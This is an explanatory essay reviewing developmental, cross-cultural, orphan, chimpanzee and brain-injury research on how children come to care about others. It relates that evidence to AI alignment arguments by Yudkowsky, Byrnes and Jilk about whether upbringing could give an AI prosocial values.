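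No study described here tests all of this, and the accounts can be combined. For example, a drive for approval might motivate a child, who then works out the rule through general-purpose learning. But several studies compare children who are around different people, which at least shows how much those people matter.

### Helping and sharing across societies

Zeidler, Tomasello and colleagues tested 336 children aged four to nine in six populations. Each child learned a marble game, then watched another child of the same age and sex play it. The player ran into two problems in each of two rounds. In one, marbles spilled through a hidden hole in a cup or bag, and the player could easily pick them up alone. In the other, the player needed to open a box that only the watcher knew how to work. The watcher could help by acting, explaining, or both.

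| Population | Helped with spilled marbles | Helped with closed box | Did both at once (box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | 62% | 85% | 34% |
| Haiǁom (Namibia) | 70% | 85% | 10% |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 45% | 75% | 12% |
| Quechua (Bolivia) | 76% | 88% | 9% |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 61% | 81% | 11% |
| Wichí (Argentina) | 67% | 84% | 7% |

(These are the model's estimated probabilities, averaged over ages.)

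Children everywhere helped more when the other child was stuck. Help with the box hardly changed between the ages of four and nine, while help with the marbles fell by 20 to 27 percentage points in every population. Older children were more selective about when help was needed. The clearest cultural difference was in how children helped. German children were about three times as likely as children from any other population to open the box and explain it at the same time, which is also how many German parents teach.

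The similarity is striking because these childhoods differ so much. German children have few chores and are rarely unsupervised, whereas Samburu children often miss school to look after livestock or siblings. The similarity does not establish that helping is innate, because helping in this game required very little of the children, and adults everywhere have reasons to encourage it. The researchers recruited through preschools and primary schools, so all the children had regular contact with adults and at least some experience of institutions.

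Sharing that requires giving up a reward varies more. House and colleagues studied 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, using a dictator game, in which only one player decides how to divide the rewards. That player could take two rewards and leave none for an anonymous peer, or take one and leave one. Before choosing, the adults watched a video in which a local person described both options as OK. About 54% of American adults then shared, compared with 20% of Shuar adults in Ecuador and 20% of Hadza adults in Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if they thought generosity was the correct choice, and also if more people in their society thought so, whatever their own opinion.

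Among the children who saw the same neutral video, young children's choices bore little relation to those of local adults. From about the age of eight, children were more likely to share in societies where adults shared more, and the relationship became statistically reliable at around ten. But in Pune, India, and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, older children shared less than adults did, perhaps because the adults there disagreed about what was right.

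In six of the societies, the researchers also randomly assigned children to watch a video of a local adult calling sharing right and selfishness wrong, or the reverse. The generous video multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish one by about 0.37. For a child with a 30% chance of sharing otherwise, that means a chance of about 65% after the generous video and 14% after the selfish one. A few sentences from an adult could make a large difference in either direction, at least for one choice made shortly afterwards.

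House and colleagues see this as evidence for a universal norm psychology. A statistical model in which responsiveness to the videos developed the same way in all six societies fitted better than one with a separate pattern for each. That supports the nativists, but adults in all six societies also teach and enforce norms, so Heyes could expect much the same result. Children in Berlin and Phoenix responded reliably by age four, while those in the other four societies did so at about six to eight. The researchers suggest that adults in the two cities may enforce rules especially early, so that young children learn to do whatever an adult calls right. If so, upbringing affects when children start responding to norms as well as which norms they learn.

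One weakness of comparing societies is that their populations might differ in innate drives as well as in customs. Following people as they move between groups partly avoids this problem. Schroeder and colleagues describe research on Hadza adults who moved from camp to camp and played a game in which each could contribute to a common pot. The best predictor of what people contributed was the average contribution of their current campmates, and their own earlier contribution did not predict it. People became more or less generous as their campmates changed, though their genes stayed the same. Random assignment gives still firmer evidence because it makes innate drives equal on average between the groups.

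### A new neighbourhood and a new adult

Schroeder and colleagues randomly assigned 99 Boston-area children aged nine to eleven to see one of two slideshows about an invented "Neighborhood X". One version showed people putting litter in the bin, returning dropped money and cleaning up graffiti. In the other, the same actors littered, pocketed the money and sprayed the graffiti. Before the slideshow, each child divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child from their own neighbourhood. Afterwards they divided another 13 with a child from Neighborhood X.

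The children quickly formed a general impression of the place. Those who saw the antisocial version expected its residents to recycle less and to keep other people's packages, although no slide showed either behaviour. Their median gift also fell from six quarters to five, while the prosocial group's stayed at six. The odds of giving less were about 3.4 times as high in the antisocial group (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.2).

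Children in both groups judged littering and keeping packages as harshly as before, and the slideshow had no clear effect on how much they later helped the researchers with a dull encryption task. That help depended more on how prosocial they thought their own neighbours were. So the children seem to have adjusted their behaviour to a place while keeping their own moral views. The researchers can't rule out that the children meant to punish people from a nasty neighbourhood, or saw them as outsiders.

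The pleasant neighbourhood did not make anyone noticeably more generous either. That may be because most of the children were already giving away about half, so they could give little more without being unfair to themselves. It may also be easier to lower a child's standards than to raise them. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study in which children readily became less prosocial in less prosocial surroundings, but only teenagers and adults readily became more prosocial in better ones.

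A longer experiment in Germany did raise prosociality. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) studied a programme called Baloo and You, which pairs primary-school children with volunteer mentors, most of them university students. Their 2018 working paper gives the details. The researchers recruited 590 children, about eight years old on average, from families with low incomes, little education or a single parent. They randomly chose 212 to be offered a mentor for up to a year and used the other 378 as a control group. Mentor and child typically spent an afternoon a week together, cooking, visiting the zoo or just talking. On average, they met about 23 times, for around 92 hours in total.

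After the programme, children offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on prosociality than the control group. Only 74% of them had been matched with one, and the estimated effect for those children was 0.40. Two years later, the difference between the groups was still 0.22. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such programmes, classes the lasting effect as statistically significant but small. At the end of the programme, the gap between poorer and better-off children without mentors was 0.23, so offering a mentor was enough to close it.

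The prosociality score needs careful interpretation because it combined three dictator games, three questions about trusting other people, and mothers' ratings of how considerate and helpful their children were. Trust is a belief about others rather than prosocial behaviour, and the mothers' ratings showed no clear effect on their own. But the children did give away more in the games, where giving more left them with fewer toys.

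Kosse and colleagues also tried to work out why the programme succeeded. The mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the poorer children's mothers, and the programme had the largest effect on children whose mothers scored low. The researchers estimated that about 40% of the effect came from contact with a more prosocial adult and another 20% from more time spent in conversation, games and similar activities. The trial didn't vary these two things separately, so the percentages depend on assumptions. Still, mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and the children did not change in either trait, which is what one would expect if they were taking after their mentors.

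This finding supports the view that particular adults matter, but it is compatible with all of the accounts based on innate norm psychology, cognitive gadgets and a drive to be liked. This is because each mentor was a generous example, a source of attention, and someone the child could come to admire. We would learn more from a trial that gave every child the same amount of time with a mentor but varied how well child and mentor got on.

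The result is compatible with twin studies that attribute almost no variation in kindness to the shared environment. If half of all children had such a mentor, and having one raised their prosociality by 0.40 standard deviations, the earlier formula, p(1 − p)d², gives a contribution to the variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.04, or about 4% of the total. In reality very few children have such a mentor, so the contribution is close to zero. The trial also doesn't refute Byrnes's claim about adult character, since the children were only about eleven at the last follow-up.

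### What changes with the company

*The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (Amir, Ahl and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of cooperation in the same children. According to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*, the team used games played for sweets to test more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities in Ecuador. Younger children in all five places mostly tried to get as much as they could. In middle childhood they moved towards local norms, especially for fairness and trust. In some societies they became more willing to turn down an unfair advantage or to share with strangers. Shuar children focused on avoiding waste, which local adults also thought right. Children often knew that they ought to tell the truth before they did so consistently. Children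 and adults in all five societies agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes, so there was little local difference in forgiveness for children to learn.

Young children were helpful in the marble game but selfish in the games with sweets, probably because helping required a smaller sacrifice. Opening a box for another child takes a few seconds, whereas sharing sweets meant giving up some that they could have kept.

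The studies suggest that some parts of prosociality appear wherever researchers have looked. Children help others when it takes little sacrifice, and as they grow older they get better at directing that help to those who need it. They become responsive to local norms by middle childhood, and they think that accidents deserve forgiveness. But communities differ in how much people will give up for a stranger, what they regard as a fair division, and how they help. The argument from human values relies heavily on people who care about others enough to make real sacrifices for them, and willingness to make sacrifices is one of the things that vary most.

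Even the features found in every society studied could depend partly on upbringing, since adults in all of these societies pass on their norms to children.

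## Children raised with little or no adult care

A direct test of whether innate drives are enough requires children who had the usual drives but very few adults they could depend on. Much of the best evidence comes from Romania, where large state institutions for abandoned children stayed open after the regime fell in 1989. Researchers ran a randomized trial in Bucharest's institutions, and another team followed Romanian children adopted by British families.

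### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 and is still the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, which pools nearly twenty years of results, reports that researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months in six institutions and excluded 51 whose medical conditions severely affected their development. Parents had abandoned the remaining 136 at or shortly after birth. The researchers drew the children's numbers from a hat to assign half to foster families and half to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution.

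Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the team and Romanian officials recruited 56 families themselves. Social workers helped the foster parents understand how children behave after living in an institution, and encouraged them to commit to the child. Children who stayed in institutions had no stable caregiver. They also spent far less time around adults than children in families do, as Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*.

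Because the researchers assigned the children to the two groups at random, any later difference in the groups' concern for others would have to come from differences in the care they received or from chance.

The difference in care was smaller than it sounds, though. The foster children had already spent an average of almost 23 months without a family. The authorities moved the usual-care children out of institutions whenever a place became available, and all but 13 had gone to live with a family by age 18. Meanwhile, more than half of the foster children had left their original foster family. The researchers still compare the children by their original random assignment, which keeps the groups comparable but probably understates the effect of a family. Both groups received some adult care, so the trial compares more care with less.

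### Callousness at age twelve

The most relevant result concerns callous-unemotional traits, such as low guilt and low empathy, measured by questionnaire. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) compared 95 of the trial children, at nearly thirteen, with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. Children who had lived in an institution scored higher on average. Boys assigned to foster care scored lower than boys assigned to usual care.

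For boys and girls together, the result depends on how one counts. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, review this research and note that the two trial groups did not differ significantly when the researchers used the full range of scores. But usual-care children were 7.20 times more likely to score above a cut-off for very high traits. (This may be a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities, but the two are close when an outcome is rare.)

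The cut-off was two standard deviations above the sample's average. In a bell-shaped distribution, only about 2% of children, or three of the 145, would score that high. The real distribution may have had a longer tail, but the sevenfold ratio probably still depends on a small number of children. The ratio also fits badly with foster care making every child a little less callous. If every child's score had fallen equally, the fall would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to produce a sevenfold ratio at this cut-off, and a difference that large would very probably have shown up in the averages of a trial with 95 children. Either foster care prevented extreme callousness in a few children and did much less for the rest, or chance put several of the highest scorers in one group.

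The scores also came from the adults looking after the children. According to the pooled analysis, foster parents may describe children more favourably than institution staff do, which could make foster care look better than it was.

Humphreys and colleagues looked for the part of foster care that had helped the boys. Their measures of caregiver behavior when the children were 42 months old included warmth and responsiveness to the child's distress. Responsiveness to distress statistically accounted for some of the difference in callousness, but warmth did not. This is only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned boys to responsive or unresponsive foster parents, and a placid boy may be easier to comfort. Pasalich and colleagues also cite research in which warm, responsive care was associated with lower callousness.

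If the result is right, a toddler may be learning by example, since a caregiver who comforts him when he cries shows him how to respond to another person's distress. But comfort also calms him and teaches him that crying brings help. If he were learning from examples of kindness in general, one would expect warmth to have an effect too.

### Friendship, anger and the response to reward

The effects of foster care on other outcomes varied widely. The pooled analysis uses 7,088 observations from 130 children aged two and a half to eighteen. The table gives the difference between the foster-care and usual-care groups in standard deviations.

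| Outcome | Difference under foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 higher | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Failure to seek or accept comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | 0.61 lower | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| Overfamiliarity with strangers (disinhibited social engagement) | 0.35 lower | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 lower | 0.03 to 0.42 |
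| Aggression, defiance and rule-breaking | 0.15 lower | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Attention deficit and hyperactivity | 0.05 lower | −0.15 to 0.24 |

The children's relationships with the adults who cared for them improved most. Aggression and rule-breaking have more to do with how a child treats everyone else, and the overall difference in these behaviors could be due to chance. A clear benefit appeared only in adolescence.

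Two studies of the children at sixteen suggest what that benefit involved. Niu, Buzzell and colleagues (2024), in *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, found average irritability of 2.6 in the foster-care group and 3.8 in the usual-care group on a scale from 0 to 12, compared with 1.3 among teenagers who had never lived in an institution. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, looked at upsetting events such as a death in the family. Each additional event by age twelve was associated with about 0.18 standard deviations more aggression and rule-breaking at sixteen in the usual-care group, but only 0.02 in the foster-care group. Families may therefore have helped these children partly by helping them cope when things went wrong, which is part of the social scaffold but isn't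 moral teaching.

Sheridan and colleagues report that teachers and caregivers rated peer relationships at age twelve about equally poor in the foster care group and the comparison group, and clearly worse in both than among children who had always lived with families.

Another finding in the same paper complicates the comparison. The children played a computer game in which a quick, well-timed press could win zero to four stars. Most children became more accurate when more stars were at stake. Usual-care children improved less than the others, while foster children were indistinguishable from children who had never lived in an institution. Sheridan and colleagues suggest that infants get nearly all their early rewards, including food and affection, from caregivers, and that a baby whose cries rarely bring anyone has little chance to learn that its actions lead to rewards. They also cite a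 study in which the brains of children from institutions responded less to positive social images.

Institutionalized infants therefore don't fit neatly into the table cell for children with ordinary drives and little upbringing. They were presumably born with ordinary drives, but by adolescence deprivation had weakened their response to reward. According to shard theory, a friend's smile helps build concern for friends because it is rewarding. If deprivation makes smiles less rewarding, a child could end up caring less about others even if children don't need a moral example to develop that concern.

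Later follow-ups cover cognition and physical health more than conduct. Humphreys, King and colleagues found in *Foster Care Leads to Sustained Cognitive Gains Following Severe Early Deprivation* that the foster-care group still had a nine-point IQ advantage at age eighteen. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports on blood fats, blood pressure and weight in participants with an average age of 22.6. Those assigned to foster care had larger waists and a higher body mass index than those assigned to usual care.

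### Romanian children in British homes

The English and Romanian Adoptees study did not assign children at random, but events in Romania removed much of the usual bias in who gets adopted. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that the children entered institutions very early and that virtually none left before the regime fell. Healthier children are therefore unlikely to have left earlier. The children's average age on entry was about ten days, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, so parents are unlikely to have given them up because of an obvious disability.

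The study compared 165 Romanian children who came to Britain between 1990 and 1992, at ages up to 43 months, with 52 British-born adoptees who had suffered no early deprivation. Sixty-four of the Romanian children had spent less than six months in an institution, including some who had come straight from families. As a group, these 64 were at no greater risk of problems with attention, emotions and social behaviour than the British adoptees. Almost all the extra risk fell on the 101 who had spent longer in an institution. Many of them had lasting problems, including autistic-type symptoms and overfamiliarity with strangers.

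Even a long stay in an institution affected children very differently. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of the 101 children had marked autism-like features in childhood. The other 75, about three in four, did not, though some of them had other difficulties.

The timing is hard to explain by a lack of moral teaching. Risk jumped at around six months of deprivation rather than rising steadily with each extra month. A nine-month-old baby has missed a lot of affection and conversation but very little instruction in fairness. By age fifteen, even the children who arrived latest had spent more than eleven years in British homes with ordinary moral teaching, which was enough time to catch up if that was all they needed. Lasting problems after so short a stay suggest that deprivation disrupted something that develops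 early, perhaps the ability to form attachments or to learn from other people.

But most of the problems that rose sharply at six months are not failures to care about others. A child can be restless, anxious and far too friendly with strangers, and still be kind. The evidence on callousness itself is much less clear. In *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012) used questionnaires completed by parents and by the adoptees themselves when the adoptees were about fifteen. They classed the top fifth of scorers as high in callous-unemotional traits. These adoptees had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest, although the difference was fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.08). With at most 135 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

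Pasalich and colleagues also note that the adoptees' average score exceeded a suggested cut-off for elevated traits when parents answered, but not when the teenagers answered for themselves. Callous people may judge their own callousness poorly, or parents who knew about the orphanage may have been quick to read a teenager's reserve as coldness.

Whatever the scores measure, high scores seldom came with serious misconduct. According to their parents' answers, 19 of the 22 teenagers (86%) with high traits and a full assessment did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that protective adoptive families may have kept callous traits from showing up as bad behaviour. If so, upbringing would have controlled what the children did without changing how much they cared. However, Kumsta and colleagues cite a large British survey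 in which about 75% of children with high traits had no conduct disorder, so the adoptees' figure may not need a special explanation.

### Six children from Terezín

Infants raised in institutions usually lack close friends as well as parents. A small group of children who survived the Nazi camp at Terezín (Theresienstadt), near Prague, lacked stable adult care but were close to one another.

In *Infants Without Families*, the psychoanalysts Anna Freud and Dorothy Burlingham (1944) recommended residential nurseries as places to observe what happens when "the whole family constellation is completely absent." The following year, Freud's colleague Sophie Dann and her sister Gertrud began looking after six German-Jewish orphans at Bulldogs Bank, a house in Sussex. *An Experiment in Group Upbringing* (Freud and Dann, 1951) describes the children's year there.

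The Therapeutic Care Journal's summary, *‘An Experiment in Group Upbringing’ by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann*, gives the children's history. The Nazis had killed their parents. The children reached Terezín between the ages of six months and one year, after passing from one refuge to another, and lived in a ward for motherless children. Fellow prisoners looked after them. They had no toys and only a bare yard for outdoor play. After the liberation they spent some months in a Czech castle and a reception camp in the Lake District, then arrived in Sussex in October 1945, when they were about three or four.

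The children broke all the toys and treated the staff with indifference or open hostility. They bit, spat and hit, called the women "stupid auntie" in German, and approached them only when they needed something. They were strikingly loyal to one another. If one child refused to go for a walk, the others refused too. They insisted that everyone get the same, and even refused different treatments for different illnesses. They quarrelled loudly but turned on any adult who tried to intervene.

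These six children showed much more solidarity than one would expect from the sharing games described earlier, in which young children often kept what they could. But those games usually involved a stranger, and these six had been together for most of their lives.

The children's loyalty and sense of fairness suggest that innate drives and constant company can produce these traits without parents, but adults may also have contributed. Adults had fed the children and kept them alive in the camp, and the children had clearly picked up things from them. At Bulldogs Bank, for example, they argued over spoons and studied the markings on them. A spoon was apparently the only possession people had in Terezín. If the children learned to prize spoons from the prisoners, they could also have learned from them that rations must be equal, though they may have worked out that rule among themselves.

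Freud and Dann argue that brothers and sisters normally enter a child's life as companions or rivals in the child's relationship with its parents. The six had no parents to compete for. Ruth, the one child known to have had an earlier bond with an adult, was the one who became envious and competitive. If Freud and Dann are right, the six got along partly because there were no adults they cared enough about to compete for, and their harmony might not have survived in an ordinary family.

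The children's loyalty was also limited to their own group at first, and they extended it to the staff only gradually. In November they began to insist that the adults take turns and share too, and early in 1946 they became helpful and considerate towards the adults. By spring they were starting to identify with the staff, although the other children always mattered more to them. Most of the kindness to outsiders that Freud and Dann recorded came after a few months of patient care at Bulldogs Bank, but during that time the children were also growing older, learning English and recovering from the camp.

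Even early on, the children may not have been hostile to every adult. The '45 Aid Society, a survivors' organization, reports in *Bulldogs Bank* that they were upset when a worker who had travelled there with them left after a few weeks.

A study of six children with no comparison group can show that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. A commenter on the journal's summary, who says they were one of the six, writes that it contains many mistakes but doesn't list them. Freud and Dann concluded that the children were "neither deficient, delinquent, nor psychotic". *Osudy deprivovaných dětí* ("The fates of deprived children"), a Czech article on their later lives, finds that people can adapt well even after severe deprivation in childhood, but by then the children had had many years of support from adults.

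### Feral children

Stories about children who grew up alone or among animals are much weaker evidence than the Romanian studies, even though a complete lack of the scaffold should make for the purest test. The best-known case is Victor of Aveyron, a boy of about twelve who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800. The physician Jean Itard spent years trying to teach him, and Victor learned hardly any speech. But nobody knew when he had lost his family or how they had treated him. Philippe Pinel, a leading psychiatrist, thought that Victor had been born with a severe mental disability, and parents may abandon a child for that reason. If Pinel was right, Victor lacked the ordinary innate endowment that the test requires.

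Other stories may not be true at all. The account of Amala and Kamala, two girls supposedly raised by wolves in India, depends almost entirely on the word of the missionary who ran their orphanage. Children who survive alone are also very unusual, and writers have long preferred stories about wild children to stories about children who were only frightened and hungry.

### What else the children went without

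Children in institutions that don't provide parents lack much else too. The Bucharest children who stayed in institutions ended up smaller than those who left, with lower IQs and a weaker response to rewards. Children who have fewer conversations also get less practice with language, which they need to follow a reason or explain a grievance. So someone who believes that innate drives are enough can accept that all the harm in these studies is real and attribute it to damage to the brain or to the drives themselves, without appealing to adults' values.

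Callousness in a neglected child may be a defense against painful feelings rather than a failure to learn to care. Pasalich and colleagues describe two routes to callous-unemotional traits. Some children are born with weak emotional responses, while others have strong feelings but learn to suppress them because they are too painful. A child in the second group may score as high on a questionnaire measuring these traits as one who never cared, but might need safety more than moral instruction.

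Recovery is just as hard to interpret, because everyone in these studies who became a caring adult had long contact with adults who already cared. A foster child who does well after two years with little adult care may owe this to innate drives, or to the foster parents, teachers and neighbours who then spent years supplying the missing examples and correction. Even the children who did well under usual care had staff around them and, in most cases, eventually a family.

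The evidence suggests that innate drives do not reliably produce ordinary social development when care is poor enough. It also suggests that children who spend their first year or two without a family can still become attached to people and considerate towards them. The argument from human values could still be right about the drives if it added the condition that somebody has to look after the child. The dispute would then be about whether the caregiver also needs good values.

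To isolate the effect of adults' values, researchers would need to compare children who received similar food, conversation and attentive care from adults with very different values. No deprivation study does this, because children in poor institutions lack all of these at once. The German mentoring trial came closer, since both groups of children lived at home and only one was offered a mentor, but all of them had already spent about eight years among socialized adults.

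## Ordinary upbringing given to unusual learners

The children in Romanian institutions had ordinary innate drives and too little upbringing. The opposite case is a learner who has attentive caregivers but whose brain differs from most people's, or who isn't human at all. If upbringing by socialized adults is enough, such learners should come to care about others.

### The detached lever

Yudkowsky's remark that kindness is not "sneezed into an AI" comes from the 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain seizes an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks that people who plan to raise an AI in a loving family are making the captain's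 mistake.

The argument starts from people's tendency to explain outcomes by whatever varies. Parents visibly differ in how warm and how strict they are, but the brain mechanisms that make a child respond to warmth or strictness are hidden and don't switch on and off. So people tend to credit the upbringing and overlook the mechanisms.

Yudkowsky then borrows a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a fur coat in response to cold needs more genetic machinery than one that grows the same coat in all weathers, because it needs everything required to grow fur, plus a way to sense cold and a connection between the two. An observer might miss this and conclude that the cold produces the coat and that genes have little to do with it. Likewise, a child who becomes kind when adults treat it kindly needs more built-in complexity than a child who would be kind however it was treated.

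A kind upbringing is therefore no shortcut for AI developers. Anyone who doesn't know how to build an AI that is kind however people treat it certainly doesn't know how to build one that becomes kind when treated well. An AI that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible would still want that after a kind upbringing.

When the adults around them speak a makeshift mixture of languages, human children turn it into a creole, a true language with a grammar that the adults' speech lacked. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the child's brain contributes a lot to what looks like absorbing a culture.

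However, casual observers, like twin studies, can also easily miss the effect of whatever nearly every home provides. So the essay explains why people might overrate parenting style, but it gives no reason to think they overrate having parents at all.

The fur-coat comparison also works best when the response is fixed in advance, since the animal's genes already specify the fur and the cold only triggers it. But children learn whichever language they grow up with, such as Portuguese in Lisbon or Japanese in Osaka, and genes have to specify far less for a general ability to learn languages than for thousands of complete languages. If upbringing only triggers values, as cold triggers fur, an AI would need them built in, but a good enough learner could take much of their content from its surroundings if values are more like vocabulary.

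Yudkowsky accepts that some information has to come from the environment, but thinks the hard part is designing a learner that ends up in the right state as a result. He pictures programmers writing that design line by line. Today's developers instead rely on training, including a stage that forces a model to imitate human text. Training spares them from writing every response by hand, but they still need to know what it has produced.

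### Instincts plus experience

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky about the loving family and has turned the objection into a rough plan, with a formula that Byrnes calls somewhat oversimplified:

suitable social instincts + suitable life experience = an AI with prosocial goals and values

The social instincts are innate drives, which Byrnes locates in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers would first work out how the circuits behind compassion and moral feeling operate, then install versions of them in an AI, preferably after weakening or removing the circuits behind spite and the urge to pick fights. Byrnes thinks the circuits for compassion and spite are distinct enough to allow this, but warns that other good and bad tendencies may be impossible to separate.

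Byrnes denies that plenty of one ingredient can make up for having none of the other, though the plus sign might suggest it. Byrnes's example is a rock, which would not end up with human values even if a loving family raised it. Byrnes cites feral children and Romanian orphans to show the effects of missing experience.

Byrnes thinks the experience need not come from a family. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI might run a thousand times faster than a brain, so twenty years of experience would take about a week. If training also required 5,000 hours of live conversation, those hours would take seven months, and competitors who skipped them would get ahead. Byrnes speculates that the AI might instead learn mostly by watching people, perhaps on sped-up videos with labels showing which characters deserve admiration.

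In 2017, Jilk and colleagues proposed something closer to a real childhood. They argued that we can sensibly reason about the safety of AI by comparing it with people if it imitates the essential computations of human thought, but not if it is another kind of AI. They suggested that basic drives towards social interaction may be essential for such an AI's intelligence to develop and useful for making it friendly. They would install these social drives first and then raise the AI in a loving family, so Yudkowsky's objection to raising an arbitrary machine doesn't apply to their proposal.

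Jilk's later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, extends the idea. It argues that no reward formula could capture human interests, and so recommends imitating the brain throughout, rather than only in perception, and then rearing the AI much like a human child. But one co-author of the 2017 paper no longer thinks the approach is adequate, and now argues that human social instincts are hard to copy and that even people who have them can behave terribly outside the societies that restrain them.

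Any copy of human instincts would probably be imperfect, as Byrnes also expects, so anyone following these plans would want to know how far a learner can differ from an ordinary child before an ordinary upbringing stops working.

### Chimpanzees in human homes

Several families have tried to bring up a chimpanzee like a human child. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, who was seven and a half months old, and raised her with their baby son for nine months. Lucy, who grew up with the psychotherapist Maurice Temerlin and his wife Jane, ate with silverware, dressed herself and learned 140 signs from American Sign Language.

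Four other chimpanzees grew up at the University of Nevada in Reno. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* reports that each had a small, stable group of caregivers, who used only sign language around the animals and followed the daily routine of a human child. One of them, Tatu, arrived at three days old. She knew five signs at 13 weeks, about 135 at age five and 215 at age 43, whereas a human five-year-old knows thousands of words.

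Chimpanzees can pick up a fair amount of human culture, but researchers disagree about how deeply this changes them. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, the strongest version of the "enculturation hypothesis" holds that living among humans fundamentally transforms an ape's mental development and makes it more human-like. That debate is mainly about thinking skills, though, and an ape could become better at imitation without becoming kinder.

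Freeman and Ross (2014) explain in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees* that many owners raise pet chimpanzees essentially as humans, with clothes and meals at the table, until the animals grow too large and dangerous to keep at home. Performing chimpanzees also typically become unmanageable in adolescence.

This is roughly what Yudkowsky and Byrnes would predict. But chimpanzees become "too large and dangerous" partly because of their strength, since a furious adult chimpanzee can do much more harm than a furious toddler. Chimpanzees also differ from children in intelligence, capacity for language, and social drives. If a chimpanzee fails to absorb human values, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible. Someone who thinks upbringing is enough for any sufficiently capable learner can say that chimpanzees aren't capable enough.

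Life in a human home also deprives a chimpanzee of an upbringing by other chimpanzees. Freeman and Ross spent 1,385 hours observing 60 chimpanzees, 36 of them former pets or performers. Those that had spent less time with other chimpanzees in their first four years groomed less later in life. Scientific American describes a study in which play among orphaned chimpanzees was more than five times as likely to turn aggressive as play among those with mothers. Some of the problems seen in home-reared chimpanzees may therefore come from missing a chimpanzee upbringing rather than from being unable to benefit from a human one.

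Human company seems to affect whom chimpanzees like. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Developmental Context Effects On Bicultural Post-Trauma Self Repair In Chimpanzees*, a study of three chimpanzees concluded that those raised by humans preferred people to other chimpanzees and had trouble forming attachments. But the sample was tiny, and laboratory research had also traumatized these animals.

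The famous cases add only a few more animals, raised in very different homes. Nim Chimpsky, the subject of another sign-language project, had about 60 caregivers and arguably no stable family. According to one second-hand account, visitors who moved freely around Washoe, another signing chimpanzee, found her charming. None of these reports measured helping or sharing in a way that allows a fair comparison with children.

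### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

A few people offer a closer comparison because they differ from their siblings mainly in having had a brain injury. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people make decisions and control their behaviour. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other was a 23-year-old man who had had a tumour removed at three months.

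Both had stable homes and college-educated parents who gave them a lot of time, and their siblings were well adjusted. The woman seemed to recover within days of the accident, but at three she hardly responded to punishment. She later stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly and had no friends. By 14 she needed residential treatment. The man's serious problems began later and included threats, occasional assaults and petty theft. Neither showed guilt or much empathy, and both neglected or endangered their children.

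The two patients had normal intelligence, but they reasoned about moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds often do. They also played a card game in which some decks paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Healthy players learn to avoid those decks and begin to sweat slightly before choosing from them. The two patients kept choosing the bad decks and never began to sweat beforehand, though a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

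Two patients can't show how often this happens, so Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, studied every patient in their registry who had suffered prefrontal damage before about age five and had no family history of serious mental illness. There were seven, apparently including the original two. The researchers compared them with seven people who had damage to other parts of the brain in childhood.

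| Problem | Prefrontal damage (7 people) | Damage elsewhere (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe social impairment | 6 | 0 |
| High impulsivity | 6 | 0 |
| Severe emotional instability | 5 | 0 |
| Marked lack of anxiety | 3 | 0 |

If the location of the damage made no difference, all six people with severe social impairment would be in the prefrontal group only about one time in 430, so the result is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. But the psychologist who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study, and families whose injured child turned out well may have had less reason to stay in touch with a neurology department. The seventh patient in the prefrontal group, a nine-year-old girl, got on fairly well at school and elsewhere, so the damage doesn't always have this effect.

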